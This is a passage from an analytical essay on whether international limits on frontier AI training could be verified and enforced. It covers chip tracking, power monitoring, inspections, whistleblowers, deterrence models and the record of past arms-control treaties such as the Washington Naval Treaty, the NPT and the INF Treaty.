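This is a real shift, and the formulas suggest that a leader can find restraint sensible without thinking disaster is likely. But a government that privately meant to race could have published the same article or made the same remark, because neither required it to give anything up. Letting the other side's inspectors into a data centre would be much better evidence of a government's intentions.

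## Can compliance be checked?

Inspectors inside a data centre could count the chips, but a chip training a forbidden model looks just like one answering customers' questions. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its verification research, governments would need to know where the chips are, how people use them, and what the resulting AI systems can do. If an agreement also restricted finished models, governments would need to know what people did with those.

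*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways to break the rules. A state could lie about what its declared chips did, report a forbidden activity honestly and hope nobody notices, run an extra job on declared chips, or use chips it never declared. A state needs only one of these to work, so the system is about as strong as its weakest check.

Most proposals start with compute because the alternatives are harder to track. Electricity has many other uses, and an algorithm fits on a pocket-sized drive. Advanced chips are more like nuclear material, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out, because they are expensive and countable, and they come from a concentrated supply chain. For example, only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

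### How many chips does a violation take?

Nvidia's H100 can in theory perform 989 trillion operations per second at a common level of numerical precision. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, assumes that training achieves 40% of a chip's rated speed, which here would be about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful FLOP per second. To finish a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, a developer would need

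10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (4 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 8.64 × 10<sup>6</sup>) ≈ 29,000 chips.

A run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP needs only about 290 chips. The table uses Parshall's figure of 1.6 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, and a price of $30,000 per chip.

| Training run | Chips for 100 days | Power | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 290 | 0.5 MW | $9 million |
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 2,900 | 5 MW | $87 million |
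| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 29,000 | 47 MW | $870 million |
| 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 290,000 | 470 MW | $8.7 billion |

Few organisations could afford the largest run, which would need as much electricity as a city, but a rich individual could pay for the smallest run. A cheat could also use fewer chips for longer. Over two years, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would need only about 4,000 chips.

### Why a fixed limit gets looser

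If better methods keep cutting the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, a model that takes 29,000 chips today will take 290 in a little over four years. Inspectors who can find a project using 29,000 chips may have no chance of finding one that uses 290.

A treaty that restricts research might slow this down. Parshall uses an estimate that efficiency would improve by 50% a year under a regime like MIRI's. At that rate, the same hundredfold fall would take about 11 years. Nobody has tried to hold back a field of research like this, so the 50% figure is a guess. The rate matters because it determines whether a compute limit is a stopgap or could last a decade.

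AI progress may recently have become much faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) examined OpenAI's published loss figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the newer rate, an improvement that used to take four and a half years would take about eight months.

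This doesn't mean that compute limits are loosening seven times as fast, because loss also falls when a company uses more compute. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who thinks that efficiency accounts for a very large part of the acceleration in AI research, but also passes on the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. OpenAI admits that its test set is small. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the accumulated research all at once. If so, the curve should flatten when the backlog runs out. Less than a year of data from one company isn't enough to settle this, so it would be unwise to sign a treaty whose limits took years to change.

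A ban on research into training algorithms could miss the larger source of progress unless it also covered data preparation. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of public methods and public data from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over that period, while better models and training recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient.

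Many new methods help a lot in large training runs and hardly at all in small ones, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* This helps inspectors, because a low cap would deprive cheats of some of the benefit of those methods and make the methods harder to discover.

A limit on perplexity would take account of better pretraining methods automatically, but inspectors would need access to the model to measure it.

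### The main ways to check

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists up to a hundred measures for checking compliance, by the count in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) sorts such measures by whether they require little or no access to the suspected country, that country's permission, or special rules for hardware. A government can start using satellites and spies immediately, but it has to negotiate to use the other methods.

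| Method | What it can detect | What a rival could learn | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register and sales records | Missing or diverted chips | Where the data centres are | Feasible for new chips, patchy for old ones |
| Satellites | Sites above about 10 MW | Little that it can't already see | In use |
| Electricity records | Smaller sites with a constant load | Patterns of industrial activity | Utilities use similar methods to catch thieves |
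| On-site inspection | Extra chips, hidden rooms, tampering | Layout, equipment and security | Quick to start if the host agrees |
| Security features in chips | Which code and data a chip used | Models and code, if the protection fails | Common, but too easy to break |
| Network taps | Data that doesn't match the declared work | Traffic between machines, if the device leaks | Designs and early engineering |
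| Power sensors in data centres | Training disguised as ordinary use | When and how hard the chips are working | Research prototypes |
| Re-running samples of training | False accounts of how a model came about | Code, data and weights, if the test site leaks | Needs computers that both sides trust |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Anything that staff know about | Whatever staff let slip | Ready, but of uncertain reliability |

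### Finding the chips

Researchers can already trace most frontier AI chips through public records. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group, linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million such chips to the companies that own them. It also identified the buildings that house 15% of the total, though it looked only for very large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that about a million chips would remain unaccounted for after more work. Those chips could in principle support 35 simultaneous runs of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, although one owner is unlikely to have them all.

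New chips are easier to account for, because officials can follow each one from the factory to a registered data centre. If they did this reliably, the hidden stock would stop growing and inspectors would only have to find old chips. The register would be sensitive, since it would give a rival a list of targets. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

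Satellite images reveal data centres mainly through their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 MW and needs cooling towers or chillers that are unusually large for the size of the building. At 1,000 chips the equipment resembles that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with no distinctive cooling. In one test, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below it, but four sites are too few to establish the exact cut-off. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that a state that tried to conceal a site might be able to hide one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, enough for a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

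A cheat could avoid large sites by using distributed training. Chips in an ordinary training run exchange updates constantly, so companies keep them close together. In distributed training, "islands" of chips each work on their own copy of the model and compare results only occasionally. Parshall calculates that this usually adds little to the compute required, except when the islands are very small and have limited memory or slow connections.

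Parshall's smallest island has 16 H100s, about the largest cluster that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unregistered. It would use about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American homes. Most businesses use far less power at night, so an island with its own meter would stand out. Utilities already look for suspicious electricity use. Sacramento's utility flagged customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts. In British Columbia, where cannabis growers were stealing electricity, the utility compared the power entering its lines with the power its meters recorded and cut annual theft by more than 80%.

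A more careful cheat would hide each island inside a business that uses at least five times as much power. Parshall estimates that the United States has about 235,000 possible hosts. If inspectors visit a random fraction f of them and the cheat uses k, the chance of finding at least one island is

1 − (1 − f)<sup>k</sup>.

A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP over two years would need about 130 islands, so inspectors who visited 2.3% of the hosts would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The first three rows below are Parshall's results, and the last applies the same method to MIRI's limit.

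| Run completed in two years | Hidden islands | Inspections a year for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 1,313 | 267 |
| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 131 | 2,649 |
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 13 | 24,112 |
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 2 | about 91,000 |

For comparison, the American workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. Under less favourable assumptions, in which small islands can hide in much larger businesses, the number of inspections needed rises to about 6,700 a year for 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and 40,000 for 10<sup>25</sup>. Splitting a project into smaller islands makes it harder to catch, because small islands have far more places to hide. If a cheat did the whole 10<sup>26</sup> run at one larger site, inspectors would need 329 visits a year, compared with the 2,649 in the table for 16-chip islands. Splitting helps only up to a point, though, because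 the cheat needs more islands and each is another chance of discovery. A run just above MIRI's limit needs so few islands that inspectors would struggle to find it through inspections.

All these figures assume that an inspector who visits an island recognises it. More importantly, they assume that the meters haven't been tampered with and that the cheat doesn't generate power off the grid. These assumptions are reasonable when a government is policing its own companies, but much less so when the suspect is a government that controls the grid, the meters and the inspectors' travel permits.

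### Checking what the chips are doing

Once chips are in a declared data centre, inspectors can visit them, seal the equipment and install cameras. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares nuclear inspection tools with possible AI counterparts. One practice that would transfer well is checking a building, during construction if possible, for rooms that don't appear on its plans. Inspectors can also confirm that chips are switched off, which is far easier than working out what running chips are doing.

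The most direct way to learn what a chip has done is to have it keep a record. A feature called secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software, which could sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a model. Many chips already have such features, but the features have a history of security flaws. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in security technologies from Intel and its rival AMD. Hardware flaws usually can't be fixed after manufacture. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and China would still have to trust chips designed by an American company.

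Separate devices avoid some of these problems, because engineers can add them to existing data centres and both sides can examine them. A network tap copies a sample of the data passing between machines, so inspectors can compare it with the declared work. Taps that copy all of this data would require companies to redesign some of their most advanced networking hardware.

A less intrusive version monitors only the traffic entering and leaving a cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that would record a digital fingerprint of all this data without relying on a processor that both sides have to trust. Its parts would probably cost less than the engineering time needed to build it. But the data centre's owner could smuggle out information by deliberately making connections fail in a pattern. The proposed remedies are to look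 for suspicious failure rates and to add fake failures that outsiders can't tell from real ones.

Power meters reveal less but may still be enough to catch some violations. Training repeats a cycle of calculation and communication, so its power use has a regular rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) showed in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* that a meter outside the chips could detect this rhythm even when the training was hidden among ordinary requests to a model. The best disguise they found still escaped detection after a day about one time in seven, but it needed 93% more compute to train an equally good model. A project that would have taken 29,000 chips would then take about 56,000.

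This is one of the more encouraging results of 2026, but it applies to synchronous training, in which all the chips work in step. During reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, the model spends much of the time generating answers, and this looks more like ordinary use. A detector built for pretraining could therefore miss much of this later stage. Kaplan notes that pretraining loss doesn't measure it either.

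Inspectors can also test a developer's account of a training run by repeating parts of it. Suppose a company divides its declared run into 10,000 segments and has falsified 100 of them. If inspectors re-run 300 at random, they have a 95% chance of picking at least one false segment, using 3% of the original compute. Even an honest company's results won't match exactly when re-run, so inspectors must decide how much difference to allow. A dishonest company might also invent a plausible record of training that never happened. Baker and colleagues think further tests could catch such forgeries, but nobody has worked out a complete set.

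The same trusted computers could run safety tests on the finished model. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted a version of this with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software. The pilot used hardware that keeps each side's information from the other, which helps with confidentiality but doesn't improve the tests themselves.

### Asking the people who know

Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, so governments could start them fairly quickly. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, not counting the builders and technicians who worked on the data centres. If 100 people know about a violation and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it, there is an 87% chance that at least one will, compared with 18% if only ten people know.

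A state that wants to cheat will therefore choose a small, loyal team and watch it closely. To encourage whistleblowers, Baker and colleagues suggest regular private meetings with inspectors, anonymous reporting and financial rewards. These measures might work well in a company but less well in a secret military project, where a whistleblower could face prison or worse. Intelligence agencies can try to recruit sources without the state's permission, although the evidence they gather is hard to show to other countries.

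AI will also weaken this method as it takes over the work of engineers. It won't replace everyone soon, because people will still have to maintain the machines. Parshall estimates that a 16-chip island needs about one repair a year, so 130 islands would keep at least one or two technicians busy, and electricians and building staff might also notice something strange. One could require AIs that do engineering work to report violations too, but a government planning to cheat would presumably remove that behaviour beforehand.

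### What inspectors could still miss

No chip register can solve the problem of existing models. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. Inspectors can confirm that a company has deleted one copy but can't prove that no others exist. Training an existing model further also takes little compute. MIRI's draft would allow 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for improving an old model, which about 29 chips can perform in 100 days, so a violator could go well past the limit with a cluster too small for satellites to find.

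Inspectors could notice the thousands of chips needed to serve a powerful model to millions of people, but using the model to plan one cyberattack might take very few chips. Baker and colleagues think on-chip features or network taps might eventually confirm that a model's weights stay encrypted on approved machines. That would help with models trained under the new system, but not with copies made before it began.

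Chip counts would also miss a small group working on a new idea with ordinary computers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores ways to check the research itself. It acknowledges that its methods could be misused and that its analysis could help people evade the restrictions, but concludes that these risks are small enough to accept.

### Checking without giving away secrets

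AI companies want to keep their models from rivals, and governments have military secrets to protect. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the ideal as a system that lets one party confirm another is following the rules without exposing the most important secrets of either.

Securing AI systems often conflicts with verifying compliance. Encrypting the traffic between machines protects it from thieves but makes a network tap useless unless the owner shares the key. A sensor installed in a data centre for verification could contain a hidden transmitter or a way to sabotage the chips. A laboratory secure enough to keep out foreign spies will also exclude foreign inspectors by default.

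One solution is a sealed computer centre that lets a lot of information in and very little out. The inspecting side supplies and guards the machines inside. The host guards the outer walls, searches people as they leave and controls every outgoing message. The machines test the host's model and release only a result such as "pass" or "fail". A thousand yes-or-no answers contain at most 1,000 bits of information, far too few to steal a model with a trillion 16-bit numbers, which contains 16 trillion bits.

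Confidential Computing, a feature of some existing chips, is meant to do the same thing without physical walls. Both sides encrypt their data so that only a program they have agreed on can read it. This would be more convenient, but it depends on the hardware security that researchers keep breaking.

Both sides could agree on a simple, open design for sensors, watch them being made and take a random sample apart. They could also keep the sensors off the internet. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools of this sort could make AI rules credible without forcing states or companies to reveal their secrets.

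Protecting model weights during inspections seems achievable because the weights are enormous. Small secrets are harder to protect. A single "yes" to an inspector could reveal that a company has automated its research, and a rival might need only a few sentences to copy a better training method. The parties would have to negotiate which questions inspectors may ask, and a leading developer will be most reluctant to answer some of the most useful ones.

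### How much confidence, and how soon?

Baker and colleagues are optimistic about the long run. They describe six largely independent layers of checks: features in chips, network taps, power and other sensors, whistleblowers, interviews, and intelligence gathering. They found a plausible answer to every problem they identified. If the layers were fully independent and each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, a violation would escape all six less than 2% of the time.

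But a government that controls the staff, the buildings and the power supply could defeat several layers at once. Baker and colleagues accept that evaders could probably get around the technical layers until substantial research is done, and that many of the devices don't exist yet. To measure chip use precisely, inspectors might need a sensor for every chip, so millions would have to be made and installed. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but would leave more room for cheating. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) deliberately made pessimistic technical and political assumptions when they analysed several possible agreements, which is sensible when so much of the equipment is untested.

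Koopmanschap and Barten are confident about tracking new chips and controlling declared ones, since inspectors can always insist on switching off machines they don't understand. They expect the search for hidden sites to be the first check to fail as violations require less compute. Their analysis doesn't cover how China and the United States would confirm each other's domestic enforcement, which is where an agreement would need the most help.

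How good do the checks have to be? Parshall uses a standard result from the theory of inspections. A rational cheat holds back if

chance of being caught > gain ÷ (gain + penalty).

A 95% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating if the gain from going undetected is less than 19 times the penalty for being caught. That may be more than enough for a company that faces ruin if caught. But for a government that expects superintelligence to give it permanent dominance, the gain could be so large that even a 99% chance would not deter it. Inspectors would then have to rely on finding the project early enough to stop it.

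More sensitive detectors also produce more false alarms. If the sensors at each of 1,000 data centres give a false alarm one day in a thousand, inspectors will face an average of one a day. Baker and colleagues suggest a series of responses, from asking for an explanation to demanding closer monitoring or a temporary shutdown. Without a procedure like this, false alarms could make rivals more suspicious of each other, even though the system is meant to reassure them.

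The evidence so far favours starting checks with large projects. Satellites, chip records, inspections and intelligence could make an undeclared training run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP very hard to hide, but not one of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Each year, better algorithms also reduce the compute that dangerous projects need, bringing them closer to a size that inspectors can't detect.

Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to try out verification methods together before other countries join. The two countries could begin with a small cluster that contains nothing valuable. The host's engineers would try to hide a training run on it, and the visitors would try to detect the run with their instruments. Without giving away much, both sides would learn the methods' error rate against people who are trying to cheat, which neither knows now.

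## Can an agreement hold when power shifts?

If inspectors find a hidden training run, the other government still has to decide how to respond. The defence analyst Fred Iklé warned in *After Detection—What?* (1961) that arms control planners had given this problem too little thought. When Germany openly sent troops into the Rhineland in March 1936, violating two treaties that required it to keep the area demilitarised, France and Britain protested but did not force the troops out.

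Exposing a violation deters the next one only if a response is likely, prompt and damaging to the violator. In the two-period example, the deal gave A 1.4 only if B, the rising state, handed over 0.4 in the second period. B could get away with handing over 0.1, so it would gain 0.3 by breaking its promise. B will keep its promise only if the chance that others notice a violation, times the chance that they respond, times the loss they inflict, exceeds 0.3.

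If others notice 95% of the time and respond 90% of the time, a loss of 0.36 is enough. If they respond only 30% of the time, the loss must be more than 1.05, which is larger than the whole prize for that period. Better sensors would barely help, since even perfect detection would only reduce the required loss to 1. Delay also weakens a sanction, because one that would impose a loss of 0.4 on B over the whole period imposes only 0.2 if governments spend half the period arguing.

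Most technical work on AI agreements covers how to detect violations but not how to enforce the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, treat the institution that penalises violations as a separate component and leave it out of their analysis. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that chips that only verify compliance give states no new power to coerce one another.

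### Making a breach less attractive

Small reciprocal steps limit what a party can gain by cheating in any one round. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed their missiles over three years while each other's inspectors watched, so neither had to disarm first. That demand had divided them over the Baruch Plan. Two AI powers could similarly lock up a tenth of their largest clusters at a time. But AI, unlike missiles awaiting destruction, can improve between steps, so one state could pull far ahead before the next step.

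Benefits that stop after a violation give states a reason not to cheat. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* notes that a state that breaks the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) can lose access to peaceful nuclear technology. An AI agreement could supply chips or a share of profits every month, and cut them off after a breach. The benefits have to be ongoing, because a state that has already received them all would lose none by cheating. They also have to matter more to the state than what it could gain by cheating. In late 2002 the United States and its partners stopped sending North Korea the fuel oil it had been receiving in return for freezing its reactors. North Korea expelled the inspectors and left the NPT within weeks.

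Sanctions take away things the violator had before the agreement, but they also hurt the countries that impose them. Gary Hufbauer and colleagues, in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), counted at least partial success in about a third of cases. Robert Pape had argued in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997) that the true figure was much lower. Both counts largely leave out threats that worked without being carried out.

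The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a "snapback" procedure to get around the veto in the UN Security Council. If a party complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could not protect the violator. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025. An AI treaty could copy it by stopping chip sales automatically unless the parties voted to continue them. However, the procedure restrained only Iran. The United States left the deal in 2018, while inspectors were reporting that Iran was complying, and faced no comparable penalty.

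A third party can also guarantee a deal. Barbara Walter found in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997) that the sides in a civil war rarely disarmed and kept the peace without an outside power's guarantee. But no outside power could force the United States or China to comply, and security assurances from powerful states can fail. Ukraine gave up its Soviet nuclear weapons after receiving such assurances in 1994 from Russia, Britain and the United States, and Russia seized Crimea 20 years later. Third countries are more useful as custodians. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia and could not quickly get it back. A neutral country could similarly hold some of the keys that large AI clusters need to run.

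### Chips that neither side controls alone

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes building such keys into the hardware. Each AI chip would carry a secure processor that checks what the chip is doing and can stop it. The chip might need regular permission from several blocs, so any bloc could stop the others' chips by withholding permission. Aarne and Petrie don't expect states to do this often. They want to give a lagging state enough leverage to make the leader slow down or share its technology, and they compare the result to a less explosive version of MAIM.

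Shared access to new models would reduce the reward for getting ahead. The leader would have to send its rival a protected copy of each new model before deploying it. The rival could then use the copy privately on its own chips, and the leader could not take it back. Such an arrangement is hard to set up without a trusted go-between, and a rival with fewer chips would still get less from the model.

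The chips could also enforce a set of rules directly, and accept new rules only if all the parties, or a large majority, had signed them. A state that wanted to leave would have to make new chips, which would give the others time to react. An agreement that relied on inspection alone would give them much less warning.

But built-in rules increase the gain from successful cheating. If one state found a software flaw that unlocked its chips, it could race ahead while its rivals' chips stayed restricted. It could also refuse to sign an update that would help the others. To make hidden flaws less likely, Aarne and Petrie suggest passing everything through two processors, one from each bloc, and shutting the chip down if their outputs differ. Such hardware would take years to spread, and states may reject it if they think one undiscovered flaw could decide the race.

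### Keeping any lead small

The most direct response to a power shift is to limit it. In the two-period example, A's chance of winning a war falls from 70% to 20%. A attacks because war now is worth 1.3 and peace is worth at most 1.1. Suppose an agreement limits B's growth and everything else stays the same.

| A's chance of winning a later war | Most that peace can give A | Does A attack? |
|---|---|---|
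| 20% (no limit) | 1.1 | Yes |
| 30% | 1.2 | Yes |
| 40% | 1.3 | It makes no difference to A |
| 50% | 1.4 | No |

B benefits from the limit too. If A's chance of winning later is 50%, B can keep the peace by giving A slightly more than 0.9 now and 0.4 later. B then keeps almost 0.7, compared with 0.5 if A attacks. A rising state can gain by making itself weaker than it could have been, provided its rival believes the limit will last. Inspectors would have to notice a breach while A's chance of winning was still at least 40%. If they noticed only when it had fallen to 20%, A would have given up its best opportunity to fight and received little in return.

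For AI, states could cap the compute in each training run, the total compute in their data centres or the measured ability of their models. Aarne and Petrie think the caps on compute would be the easiest to enforce. But a state with more chips could use them to run more AI systems as researchers and widen its lead without breaking any cap on training. Limits on measured ability would address this better if they relied on tests that a determined developer couldn't fool, but no such tests exist.

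A leading state might instead offer a "sovereignty guarantee", under which it would keep advancing but promise not to develop weapons that threatened others, such as a defence that made their nuclear missiles useless. The leader would give up much less this way. But by the time somebody invented a dangerous weapon that the promise didn't cover, the lagging state might be too weak to object. Aarne and Petrie expect lagging states to demand a balance of power early, while they still have leverage.

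They also calculate when a state would break an agreement. Let staying in be worth 1, and let winning the race be worth W. If the first state to break out wins with probability q, and a renewed race ends in catastrophe with probability d, it stays in as long as

W × (1 − d) × q < 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 (W) and the chance of catastrophe (d) is 10%, a state defects only if its chance of winning (q) is above 74%. Fast detection helps by keeping q close to one half. But if W is 2, the threshold falls to 56%, and d would have to rise to about 33% to bring it back to 75%. The same calculation applies to joining. With W at 1.5, a leader with an 80% chance of winning would stay out if it put d at 10% and join if it put d at 20%.

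In the model, defeat by a rival is as bad as extinction. Aarne and Petrie accept that this can understate the temptation to defect. They also hold the value of the agreement fixed, the assumption that a power shift is most likely to break. If a state expected to lose ground under the agreement and valued staying in at only 0.8, the 74% threshold would fall to 59%. A treaty may therefore need regular renegotiation even if nobody has cheated.

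### What happened to earlier agreements

| Agreement | First formal talks or drafts to entry into force | Known or alleged violations | Exits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 1921–1923 (21 months) | Italian cruisers over the size limit | Japan gave notice in 1934; the treaty ended in 1936 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1965–1970 (4½ years) | Secret programmes in Iraq, Libya and North Korea | North Korea in 2003 |
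| Biological Weapons Convention | 1968–1975 (6½ years) | Soviet and Iraqi weapons programmes | None |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980–1997 (17 years) | Syrian gas attacks; poisonings that Britain blames on Russia | None |
| INF Treaty | 1981–1988 (6½ years) | A Russian cruise missile, according to Washington | United States in 2019 |
| Open Skies Treaty | 1990–2002 (12 years) | Russian limits on flights over Kaliningrad | United States in 2020, Russia in 2021 |
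| Montreal Protocol | 1986–1989 (2 years) | Illegal production of CFC-11 in China | None |

The Washington Naval Treaty is the closest precedent for limiting a rising power. After the First World War, President Woodrow Wilson proposed adding more than 50 major ships to the American fleet, enough to overtake Britain's, but voters didn't want to pay for them. The United States instead accepted equality with Britain, while Japan was allowed three tons of battleship for every five of theirs (Somogyi and Blanton, *The Washington Naval Treaty*, 2022). The talks opened on 12 November 1921 (1914-1918-online encyclopedia, *Washington Conference 1921-1922*, 2021). The powers signed the treaty in February 1922 and exchanged ratifications in August 1923 (official text in UK Foreign Office, *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States*, 1924).

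The treaty's signatories scrapped dozens of ships, then competed in whatever the treaty limited less. Their navies had used most of their battleship allowances but little of their aircraft carrier allowances, so they built carriers, which mattered more in the next war. Kaplan similarly worries that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning.

Japan resented its smaller share and, after invading Manchuria, gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty. Its delegates walked out of the follow-up talks on 15 January 1936. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, American and British leaders were not alarmed because they expected to win any race, and the *Los Angeles Times* announced, "So now for a naval race!" The treaty saved a great deal of money for over a decade, but it could not satisfy a state that had decided to change its position among the powers.

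In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably deserves some of the credit. The treaty has been less effective with states determined to build a bomb. North Korea left it in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

Iran shows how enforcement can damage detection. The United States and Israel bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and inspectors have since been unable to visit those sites or verify its stockpile of highly enriched uranium. In November 2026 Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that talks on resuming inspections could not proceed under threat of attack, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed while it is under threat* (2026). The agency had voted in September to refer Iran to the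 Security Council, according to *伊朗专家会议呼吁审议退出《不扩散核武器条约》* by 刁 and 沙达提 (2026) for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. By 23 November Iran's parliament was ready to pass a law on leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty if the leadership chose to, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars* (2026). Supporters of MAIM, and of the right to attack in MIRI's draft, should expect a bombed state to shut out the inspectors whose reports could prevent another attack.

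The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and two years later founded Biopreparat, an apparently civilian network of 30,000 to 40,000 employees that secretly developed weapons. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. The West learned the programme's size only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) draws a close parallel between this case and the difficulty of checking military AI. The case also shows the risk of relying on whistleblowers, since tens of thousands of people kept the secret for 15 years.

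The Chemical Weapons Convention has a permanent inspectorate, and by July 2023 its members had destroyed every stockpile they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. But Syria had kept some of its stockpile back, and it used the nerve agent sarin in 2017, four years after joining. The other members eventually suspended its voting rights, a punishment that was certain and public but very mild.

The INF Treaty eliminated 2,692 missiles. It failed after Washington accused Russia of building a banned missile, but power had also shifted because China, which had never joined, had built a large missile force. The Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly unarmed observation planes over one another's territory, lost its two most important members in 13 months, even though it limited no weapons. Finke adds the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the United States left in 2002 because it wanted the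 missile defences the treaty banned.

The Montreal Protocol has done best. In 2018, scientists noticed that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, were rising. Researchers used monitoring stations to trace much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions soon fell back. China had little reason to defend a few illegal factories, so embarrassment was enough to make it act.

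### Does AI resemble the successes?

The agreements reached fastest had few essential parties. An AI agreement would also have few for now, because the United States and China could settle most questions between them. The number will grow as dangerous training gets cheaper, and leaving out a new power can undermine a deal. The INF Treaty was between the United States and the Soviet Union, and China's buildup of the missiles it banned was one reason the United States gave for withdrawing.

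An agreement is also more likely to hold if the parties can see what it limits. Battleships are hard to hide, and missiles need bases and launchers. Large data centres are visible too, but algorithms and small projects are easier to conceal, much as a weapons laboratory in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, could pass for a vaccine plant.

Military value is the biggest obstacle to an agreement on AI. Chemical and biological weapons were easier to give up, because gas is of limited use against soldiers with masks and the United States still had nuclear weapons when it gave up biological ones. Dasdan judges that almost every advance in civilian AI also adds to military potential. Armies and profit-seeking companies would each keep developing AI even if the other lost interest.

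AI also lacks substitutes like the ones that made the ozone problem easier. Alarm changed more than any other condition in 2026, when leaders in both countries began to talk about losing control. But nobody can yet measure the danger from superintelligence and put it on a map, as scientists could with the ozone hole.

These comparisons are weak evidence. Seven agreements are too few to separate the effects of five conditions that often occur together, and nobody knows what would have happened without the treaties. High compliance can also make treaties look more effective than they were. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that states mostly sign treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. The United States, for example, renounced biological weapons in 1969, three years before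 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. A halt to frontier AI would require far more of states, so it would need much stronger enforcement than most of these treaties had.

The same selection appears in plans for military AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that proposals often focus on narrow capabilities where both sides want limits and can verify them. Such agreements are worth having, but their success would be weak evidence that states would keep a promise to give up a decisive lead.

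### Treaty time and AI time

The median agreement in the table took six and a half years to enter into force. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, a compute limit proposed at the start of that period would, by the end, allow a model as capable as one that would initially have needed about 1,260 times the limit. If the agreement took effect as quickly as the Washington treaty, the factor would still be about seven. OpenAI's loss figures suggest that progress sped up further in 2026. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months, so the lead could change hands several times before a typical treaty took effect.

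Some delays are avoidable. Governments can apply a treaty provisionally before their parliaments ratify it, and less formal deals, such as the one on the US-China incident channel, can be much quicker. Under the Montreal Protocol, if members can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority that includes most rich and most developing countries can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered. The change then applies to every member without new ratification. An AI treaty could update its compute limits in the same way, but great powers would be giving up the veto that MIRI's draft offers them.

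### Preparing before the crisis

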